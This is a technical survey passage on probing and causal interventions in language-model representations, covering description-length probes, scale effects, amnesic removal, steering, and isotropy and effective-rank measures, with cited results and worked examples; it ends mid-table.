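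The models must then differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" without offering one. Their objection weakens the case for choosing probes by selectivity, but I(T; R) can't replace selectivity for ranking objectives. The two kinds of control may also differ little in practice. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that later work found them almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

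### Description length

Ease of extraction can be defined by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes two ways to measure this.

Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

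L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | their representations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block costs 100 bits for any model. On model A, a probe trained on 100 labels needs 0.9 bits for each of the next 300, and a probe trained on 400 needs 0.3 bits for each of the last 600. The total is 100 + 270 + 180 = 550 bits. On model B the smaller training set is already enough to get the cost down to 0.4 bits, and the final probe is no better than A's. The total is 100 + 120 + 180 = 400 bits. A test of the final probes would find no difference, but the code is shorter for B because its probe needs fewer examples.

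The length of the variational code is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, at the precision the task requires, plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. A property that needs a large, finely tuned probe therefore has a long code.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task. On the word vectors below the first layer, an MLP probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so judging by accuracy, the random tags seem better represented. A word's vector at this level is the same in every context, so it completely determines the word's random tag but not whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe sizes, while ranking them by code length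 gave the right order for all ten.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With one probe seed, accuracy was higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). The two layers' code lengths differed clearly with both seeds. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report how probing results vary across seeds and data splits, which would reveal reversals like this one.

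The method also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. On a second dataset, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random layers above trained word vectors, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. Voita and Titov say their two codes agree, which is true for large differences but not always for small ones. For coreference at the second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

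Description-length probes remain in use, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but Belinkov points out that the result still depends on the chosen probe and dataset. The length of an online code for a linear probe measures how quickly the probe learns, and another family of probes could rank the models differently. A short code also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Testing that requires intervening on the model.

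### Why the scale of the activations matters

Two models can differ in the size of their activations for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar, and this alone can change a probe's score. Many researchers regularise their probes by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss:

average of −log p(correct label) + λ‖A‖²

Suppose every vector in model B is one-tenth the size of the matching vector in model A. A probe on B can make exactly the same predictions as a probe on A if its weights are ten times larger, but its penalty is a hundred times larger. In general, if each vector h is scaled to ch, the probe's weights A must become A/c to give the same predictions, and the penalty becomes λ‖A‖²/c². Using the same λ for both models therefore regularises their probes by different amounts.

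Suppose λ is 0.01 and a yes-or-no probe needs a single weight of 2 on model A but 20 on model B. The penalty is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 on A and 0.01 × 20² = 4 on B. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of only 0.69, so the probe on B has a lower total of loss and penalty if it keeps its weight small and its predictions closer to 50%. This makes the loss worse but might not reduce accuracy, because a small positive weight gives the same yes-or-no answers as a large one. With 768 weights, accuracy can fall too, because the penalty favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, even if directions with less variation predict the label better.

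Dropping the penalty doesn't entirely solve the problem, because larger activations also make each training step change the probe's scores more. A fixed learning rate and number of steps therefore suit some scales better than others. This affects online codes, which are shorter when the probe learns quickly. It can also affect selectivity, since Hewitt and Liang found that the right amount of regularisation could reduce accuracy on the control task much more than on the real task.

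A simple correction is to divide each model's activations by a single number, so that both models' activations have the same average size, and then choose λ separately for each model on held-out data. Many researchers instead rescale each of the 768 numbers in an activation to have the same variance. This also removes differences in overall size, but it magnifies directions that a model barely uses, and so can hide a difference between the models that a researcher may want to measure.

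### Early attempts to rank objectives

Zhang and Bowman made an early attempt to use probes to compare objectives under matched conditions. They trained LSTMs on four tasks: language modelling, translation from English to German, skip-thought (generating the neighbouring sentence) and autoencoding (reproducing the input). For every task, they used matched amounts of text from the same collection. The table gives probe accuracy on the first layer of LSTMs trained on 5 million sentences. Where they trained versions with and without attention, it shows the better result.

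| Training task | Parts of speech, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.2 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 |
| Translation | 95.9 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| None (random weights) | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Lookup table, no model | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

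Language modelling came first in every column, and a language model trained on 1 million sentences beat translation models trained on 5 million. This is reasonable evidence that language modelling made grammar easier to extract than skip-thought or autoencoding did. Its lead over translation is at most 1.2 points in this table, and it is hard to tell how much of that is chance with only one trained model per setting. The order of the lower rows depends on how much data the probe was trained on. Random weights beat autoencoding on both tasks when the probe used all the training data, but lost on both when it used 1%.

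*How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (Alajrami and Aletras, 2022) compares BERT models trained on five objectives. The models had the depth and width of GPT-2 Small and were trained on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Two of the objectives seemed likely to teach a model about language: predicting masked tokens, and detecting which words in a passage had been shuffled or replaced. The other three seemed unlikely to. For each masked token, the model had to predict only its first character, the sum of its character codes modulo 5, or a random number from 0 to 4.

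They then trained MLP probes, not linear ones, to predict nine properties of sentences, with 100,000 training sentences for each. The input was the vector for the marker that BERT places at the start of a sentence. The table shows the scores for two of the probes and the average of all nine, using each model's best layer and averaging over three runs. It also shows each model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training of the whole model. The scores for untrained models come from an earlier study by Jawahar and colleagues.

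| Objective | Two words swapped? | Object singular or plural? | Average of nine probes | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 86.5 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Shuffled or replaced words | 91.3 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| First character | 85.0 | 86.4 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Character codes | 82.7 | 84.7 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Random labels | 68.9 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 56.4 |
| Untrained | 50.1 | 63.7 | 58.2 | – |

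Training a model to predict only the first character of a hidden word gave the same average probe accuracy as training it to predict the whole word. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the objective may matter less than the data and the size of the model. Their results support this slightly more strongly than their text suggests. They write that masked prediction scored 83.6% at identifying the main constituents of a sentence, but in their table that is the score for detecting shuffled words. Masked prediction scored 76.9% at identifying constituents, below both character-based objectives.

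Still, similar probe scores don't show that the models are equally good. The GLUE scores of the masked and first-character models differ by 3.1 points, so the nine probes detect little of what separates these two models. Masked prediction also does little to directly train a model to collect information about the sentence in the opening marker, so probes on the other tokens might have ranked the objectives differently.

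The one large gap, for random labels, is hard to attribute to the objective because Alajrami and Aletras trained that model with a learning rate 20 times lower than the one they used for masked prediction. In their eight-layer models, where the two rates were equal, the gap in the probe average was 1.9 points instead of 9.1. The larger random-label model also scored lower on GLUE than the smaller one (56.4 against 69.3), which suggests that its learning rate limited its performance.

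The choice of layer matters just as much. Probes for sentence length scored 96.0% on the masked model and 95.0% on the random-label model at the best layer, but 73.9% and 93.6% at the last layer. A study that probed only the last layer would have found that the model trained on random labels represented sentence length best.

Both studies are old, and neither used a GPT-2-style model trained on next-token prediction. Touchent and de la Clergerie found a 10.6-point gap in detecting hidden medical facts, which suggests that differences can be larger on harder properties.

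### When the probe resembles the training target

A probe is biased towards a model whose training already rewarded something close to the probed property. The reason is that the unembedding matrix is itself a kind of linear probe. If w(are) and w(is) are its rows for "are" and "is", and h is the rescaled final representation, then

log [p(are) / p(is)] = (w(are) − w(is)) · h

Training for next-token prediction creates a direction that separates plural from singular subjects at the position before the verb, because the model has to predict the verb's form there. A linear probe for grammatical number at that position only has to find this direction. Masked training encourages the same separation mainly where the verb is masked, so the choice of position can decide which objective gives higher probe accuracy.

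Zhang and Bowman suggest that language modelling may have come first in their comparison partly because its training resembled their probing task. Their language models had a loss for every token, unlike the encoders trained on the other tasks, and their probes predicted one label per token. The same concern applies when Teoh and colleagues use probes to predict upcoming tokens from representations trained with next-latent prediction.

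The study by Alajrami and Aletras contains a likely case. One of their probes detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and one of their training objectives is to detect shuffled words. The model trained on that objective scored 91.3% on the probe, against 86.5% for the model trained with masked prediction. The gap was much wider in the middle of the network, at 83.3% against 60.0% in layer 6.

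Resemblance between the training objective and the probe task doesn't explain all of the results. The same objective also trains the model to spot words replaced at random, yet the model scored 59.6% on a probe for replaced nouns and verbs, below the 61.7% for masked prediction. The model trained on shuffled and replaced words still leads masked prediction by an average of 1.4 points on the six probes that don't test for replaced words, swapped words or clauses in the wrong order.

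## Does the model use the information a probe can read?

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a property that an early layer used can remain readable long after its last use. A property can also be readable as a by-product, as when a model that tracks word positions makes sentence length easy to decode, whether or not the model uses the length. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and measure how the output changes.

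### A readable direction with no effect

In a made-up model, the final representation before the verb has just two numbers, h = (a, b). The first is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. The second usually has the same sign as the first, but it is noisy and has the wrong sign in one sentence out of ten. The unembedding matrix has the row (0, 1) for "are" and (0, −1) for "is". Leaving aside the final rescaling,

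log [p(are) / p(is)] = (0, 2) · (a, b) = 2b

A probe that reads only *a* is always right, and a least-squares fit would give that probe. But *a* doesn't affect the verb, and the model produces the wrong verb in a tenth of sentences. The table shows the effect of editing the representation of one plural sentence.

| Edit | New h | Probe's reading | log [p(are) / p(is)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.8) | Plural | 1.6 |
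| Remove a | (0, 0.8) | Undecided | 1.6 |
| Swap in a from a singular sentence | (−1, 0.8) | Singular | 1.6 |
| Steer by subtracting 3 from a | (−2, 0.8) | Singular | 1.6 |
| Remove b | (1, 0) | Plural | 0 |

Removing, swapping and steering are the usual causal tests. Here all three change the probe's reading but not the verb, while removing b changes the verb without affecting the probe's reading.

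The way researchers fit a probe can make this outcome more likely. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a least-squares probe gives each principal direction of the activations the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance.

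Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. For each probe, they took the activation along its direction from one person's prompt and put it into another's, then measured how far the predicted decade was from the first person's decade of birth. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, but intervening along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe fitted worse but reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained to change the output. Testing on new data revealed the unpenalised probe's problem in Llama, but not in a four-layer toy transformer, where it predicted new data better than the penalised probe and still had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most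 probes are classifiers.

### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced the removal test in its modern form. They train a linear probe and subtract the part of each representation that lies along the probe's direction ŵ:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They put the remaining representation back into the model. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. In a second control, they give the model the correct labels back and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

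Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, which has the same width as GPT-2 Small (768). BERT's accuracy starts so high because its input included the words it had to predict. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
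| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify where phrases start far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59.3% of the time, but removing that information did not hurt the model's predictions. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can read a property at a layer even if the model doesn't use it from that layer on. The model may have used it earlier. Removing information about phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 slightly reduced BERT's accuracy when it predicted hidden words.

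The grammatical-relation row is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal, leaving accuracy at 4.7% compared with 8.7%. The paper then removed only one direction per class, the difference between that class's average representation and the average of the rest. This left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. BERT's predictions seem to depend on grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points rather than 85.

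Li and colleagues ran a cruder version of this test on GPT-2 by removing the attention heads most essential to each property. Removing the heads for named entities raised the language-modelling loss by 4.22, the largest increase for any property. Probe accuracy again predicted a property's importance poorly. They acknowledge that the removed heads may also have carried other information.

In any removal test, if performance falls much further than it does after deleting random directions, later layers depended on something in the deleted directions, which could be the property or something correlated with it. If performance doesn't fall, the model may not need the property, or the removal may have missed a copy of it.

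### Copies that survive removal

Many studies remove only the first direction a probe finds. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this can't show whether a model needs a property, and gives the example of a representation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). Suppose a probe reads the first copy and a researcher deletes it. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the second copy still contains y. If the model reads the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on y.

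Jiang trained four-layer models of five architectures on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even (parity), composing permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Repeated removal reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Removing a single direction had reduced it by 0–4.9% according to the main text, but an appendix gives 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the size of the difference between single and repeated removal is uncertain.

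Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models of about GPT-2 Small's size. In Pythia-160M, removing one direction reduced parity accuracy by at most 3.6 points at any layer. Removing up to 256 of the 768 directions eliminated 71% of above-chance accuracy, compared with 2.4% for random directions. In Mamba-130M, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, the losses were 89% and 1.3%. The results varied a lot between the four seeds, and a newly trained probe on Mamba still reached 63.5%, so the removal was incomplete. On brackets, Pythia lost 42% from random removal alone, which makes its 92% loss from targeted removal harder to interpret.

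Despite Jiang's argument, single-direction tests can still show that later layers read a direction, if removing it causes a much larger drop in performance than removing random directions of similar variance. They don't show that the information was unavailable elsewhere. The study's most convincing negative result came from one small Mamba model on parity, where removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained probe to chance but didn't hurt the model's performance. Even there, the value could have remained in a nonlinear form.

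The rest of the model can also mask the effect of a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its contribution, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy compensation for individual heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components already counteract a signal in the intact model and do so less as the signal weakens, rather than switching on as backups. They found this behavior in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task. If two training objectives produce different amounts of this counteraction, the same ablation will understate one model's dependence on the signal more than the other's.

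### Swapping a value between inputs

A swap replaces a property's value with another value that the model itself produces. The researcher runs the model on a base sentence, such as one with a plural subject, and a source sentence with a singular one. If v is the unit direction under test, the edit to the base activation is

Δh = (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are", later layers read grammatical number from v. This change is more specific evidence than a fall in accuracy, because general damage would rarely produce the verb that matches the source sentence. If the verb doesn't change, the model isn't using v at that layer and position, though it may be using a copy of the same information in another direction.

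In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to check whether an edit changed the subject's number as intended and preserved the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". At the last layer, pushing representations across a series of linear boundaries scored 1.00 for changing the target and 0.72 for preserving the distractor. Removing directions found in the same way scored 0.33 and 0.78. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear edits were more reliable than either.

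Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural. The checking probes were therefore never trained on representations like those that removal produces, and the low score may partly reflect the probes' unreliability on such inputs.

An edit can also damage the model in ways that no list of properties covers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked for this in Gemma-2-9B by counting how often the model still gave a valid "True" or "False" answer after an edit, and it always did. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then removed features that a truth probe read. Removing those that the model's answer was also sensitive to changed up to 27% of answers, while removing those that only the probe relied on changed 6% and removing random features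 changed 1%. When they chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, giving h + λŵ, and tests whether the output shifts as the probe predicts. If it does, the direction can influence the output, though a large λ can push the activation to values it never has in normal use. If it doesn't, the test shows only that this direction isn't an effective control at this strength and layer.

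*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested steering at eight training checkpoints in each of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It used four families of tasks built around contrasting answer formats. From step 1,000 onwards, probes separated the two classes almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of at least 0.990. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering moved the answer the wrong way.

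About two of 48 results would pass Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of any effect. The early failures are also unsurprising, because the models could barely do the tasks. At step 1,000, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.534, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The end of training is a better test because the AUROC had reached 0.968, and steering still did nothing. Xun describes information as becoming readable before it becomes causal, but the only helpful effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. There is stronger evidence that the direction is readable and stays ineffective.

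*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) reports similar failures. It gave eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two shapes were related, for example parallel or tangent. Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on macro-F1, an average of per-class scores for which chance was 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time.

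Part of this gap arises because the probes learned the task from thousands of labelled pairs while the models had only a prompt, and that part has no bearing on whether the models use the information. Correcting for the models' preferences among the answer words raised their scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699. This improvement doesn't prove that the models already had the relation in a usable form, since fine-tuning can also change the representations, and a decision-tree method trained on the raw coordinates reached about 0.70 with enough data.

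The interventions also provide limited evidence that the model uses this information. Restoring an undamaged activation recovered many of the probe's predictions, but this does not show whether the model's answers recovered too. Steering did target the answers, but at the greatest strength it produced the intended one in at most 7.0% of cases, compared with up to 8.2% for random directions.

One explanation for such gaps is that the features that produce a probed direction differ from those that produce the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced both sets of features in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that contributed only to the next token always changed it and barely affected the probe. Selecting features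 this way partly guarantees the result, and the toxicity features might still affect later tokens. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed 25% of next tokens.

### Comparing two training objectives

Two models can have equal probe accuracy for a property but use it to different degrees. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on images as well as text. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both. Intervening on a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon and −7.3 points in BAGEL, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models differ in much more than their training objective, so the comparison can't identify what caused the difference.

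Ranking models by probe accuracy can also reverse their order by how much the probed direction affects the output. Suppose a second made-up model stores only the noisy number b. A probe on this model is right 90% of the time, compared with 100% for the first model, but the second model's probed direction controls the verb, while the first model's has no effect on it.

When one of the models uses masked prediction, it matters whether the tested word is visible or hidden. Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 11 when the word was visible, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was hidden. It makes sense to compare BERT with a next-token model at positions where both have to predict the same unseen word.

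Differences in activation scale can distort the size of the effects. Suppose model A stores grammatical number as a value b, which is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Model B uses +0.1 and −0.1 but has later weights ten times larger, so the two models' outputs are identical. If the log-odds of "are" are 2b in A and 20b in B, subtracting 1 from b lowers them by 2 in A and by 20 in B. B looks ten times easier to steer, although the models compute the same thing. Replacing each model's plural value with its own singular value lowers the log-odds by 4 in both, because b falls by 2 in A and by 0.2 in B.

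Ahmad and colleagues turn this into a general scale. For a pair of inputs that differ only in the property, let m be the midpoint of the two activations along the chosen direction, and Δ the partner's activation minus the original's. The edited activation is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two classes, and −1 swaps it fully to the other class. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the contributions of most of the later components tested changed almost linearly with the dose between 1 and −1. They levelled off beyond −1, so comparisons are safest between 1 and −1.

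The same scale shows why setting an activation to zero can be an unfair test. If a model stores singular as −1 and plural as +1, zero is the midpoint and removes the distinction. But if another model stores them as 3 and 5, zero lies well beyond singular, at a dose of −4 for a plural sentence. The edit then makes every sentence look strongly singular, so it tests steering rather than removal.

Xun's study has a related problem. The typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, while the steering edits kept the same lengths. Xun divides the effect of a unit-length edit by this size. The result is at most 0.11% in the three largest models at the end of training, and Xun concludes that the output depends less and less on the direction. But this ratio shrinks whenever activations grow, even if a unit-length edit changes the output as much as before.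 Multiplying by the size instead would estimate the effect of a natural-sized change. For the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of training, that effect is about 0.005 in the answer score. This is still negligible, but the shrinking ratio doesn't show that the output came to depend less on the direction during training.

Scale differences can affect the output too, since one model may simply give more extreme scores. When a researcher copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one, as Jiang does, the effect can be expressed as a share of the gap between the two runs:

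recovery = (edited score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

In removal tests, Jiang compares models after deleting the same number of directions from each. For tests of a single direction, Jiang adds random control directions whose variance is within 20% of the probe direction's. The probe and the edit must also act on the same activations. For Pythia, the standard software returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation, but an intervention on that layer changes them before the normalisation, so a researcher can easily probe the normalised activations and edit the unnormalised ones.

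## What do effective rank, isotropy and dimension measure?

Effective rank, isotropy and dimension summarise how a model's representations spread out in space. Unlike probes and interventions, these measures don't require labels or a property chosen by the researcher, such as grammatical number. Researchers use them to argue that one training objective produces more compact or more even representations than another. Each measure reduces the vectors of many tokens to one number, and sometimes a single direction or token largely determines that number.

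### Effective rank and the decay exponent

Stack the representations of many tokens into a matrix, one row per token. The matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, use the standard formula

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

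The sum is the entropy of the directions' shares. Effective rank is highest when all the shares are equal, and it falls towards 1 as one direction takes a larger share. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) puts the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix into the same formula. For centred data, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values, so large directions count for more than they would with the singular values themselves.

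Suppose 100 directions all have a singular value of 1. Each has a share of 0.01, and the effective rank is 100 whether the shares are computed from the singular values or their squares. If one singular value rises to 100, its share of the singular values becomes 100/199, or about half. The entropy is then 0.35 + 2.63 = 2.98, so the effective rank is e^2.98, or about 20. With squared values, the share is 10,000/10,099, or about 99%, and the effective rank is about 1.1. The other 99 directions haven't changed, and an unpenalised linear probe could read them as well as before.

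The participation ratio is a similar count. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, it equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for isotropy, which it defines as equal variance in every direction. The score simplifies to (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1), where d is the number of dimensions.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also fit a decay exponent α, which assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law:

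λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. Equal eigenvalues give α = 0, and α rises as variance concentrates in the first few directions. The fitted α depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes. In the example, a least-squares line through all 100 eigenvalues gives α = 0.39, while leaving out the largest gives α = 0.

| Measure | 100 equal singular values | One raised a hundredfold |
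|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values | 100 | 19.7 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 100 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.02 |
| Decay exponent, fitted to all 100 | 0 | 0.39 |

### Average cosine and GPT-2's outlier dimensions

Something close to this example occurs in GPT-2 Small. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the representations u and v of randomly chosen words:

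anisotropy = average of (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly sampled words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the representations occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates produce this cone. The cosine is a sum of 768 terms, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. Across 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer was 0.885. One coordinate contributed 76% of it, and three together contributed 97%. The same three also largely determined which pairs had high cosines. Without them, similarity in the remaining 765 coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original similarities.

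They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2's last layer, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. But they did this after layer normalisation, so a large value could still have affected the scale of the other coordinates. Li, Agrawal and colleagues report a similar contrast for whole directions in Pythia-1B. Removing the top 10 directions left its accuracy on science questions almost unchanged (0.849, compared with 0.838), while keeping only those 10 reduced it to 0.225.

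Average cosine is also a poor measure of shape. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector. Average cosine therefore rises when the cloud of points moves away from the origin, even if the cloud keeps its shape.

### What centring and standardising do to the scores

Rudman and colleagues found that the entries of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine similarity close to 0 for almost any cloud of vectors. Rudman and colleagues illustrate this with three centred two-dimensional clouds, whose variance along one axis is 1, 3 or 75 times the variance along the other. All three are perfectly isotropic when measured by average cosine similarity.

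How centring affects effective rank depends on why a coordinate is an outlier. Centring removes the outlier if the coordinate is large but nearly constant, but not if it also varies a lot between tokens, as in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the variation in cosine similarity after centring.

Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. In the 100-direction example, this restores an effective rank of 100 if each direction lies along its own coordinate. In GPT-2, it made cosine similarity match human judgements of word similarity more closely, including in the last layer, where centring alone did little.

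But the effect of standardising depends on the choice of coordinates. If a two-dimensional cloud has variances of 100 and 1 along its two axes, standardising makes both variances 1, so the effective rank becomes 2. If the original cloud is first rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate has a variance of 50.5 and the correlation between them is 0.98, so standardising leaves the cloud as elongated as before. If one objective produces outliers in single coordinates and another spreads them over many, standardising will correct the first model's scores but not the second's.

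### Partition-function isotropy

A different isotropy score uses exponentials. For a unit vector c and representations xᵢ, let

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · xᵢ)

The isotropy score is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, taken over the eigenvectors c of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of representations. It is 1 when Z is the same for every eigenvector, and it falls when the representations extend further along some eigenvectors than others.

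For four points at (±3, 0) and (0, ±1), Z is 22.1 along the first axis and 5.1 along the second, so the score is 0.23. Dividing all the coordinates by ten raises the score to 0.98, although the shape is the same. The score therefore depends on magnitude unless the vectors are first given a fixed length, although Kulkarni and colleagues call it independent of magnitude. It also failed Rudman and colleagues' rotation test, possibly because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, while Z(c) and Z(−c) can differ.

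Kulkarni and colleagues apply the score only to the unembedding matrix, because they consider it unreliable for a limited sample of representations. In their models, weak weight decay was associated with low isotropy. They suggest that the matrix's rows had grown along a few directions, which the exponential amplified.

### Nearest-neighbour dimension

Effective rank counts straight directions. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can have a high effective rank, although one number is enough to specify a position along it. Intrinsic dimension is meant to be the number of coordinates needed on such a curve or surface. The TwoNN estimator calculates it from the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of n points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

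dimension = n / Σ log(r₂ / r₁)

In a high-dimensional space, volume grows so quickly with distance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest. If the second is typically 5% further away, the estimated dimension is 1 / log 1.05, or about 20. Near-duplicate points lower the estimate because they make the distance to the nearest neighbour very small. Noise can raise it, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed on synthetic data.

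In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the dimension of six models from about 1,800 vectors per layer, computed from Wikipedia text. The second estimator in the table, MLE, uses more neighbours per point than the first.

| Model | Width of representations | TwoNN, highest layer | MLE, highest layer | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
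| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
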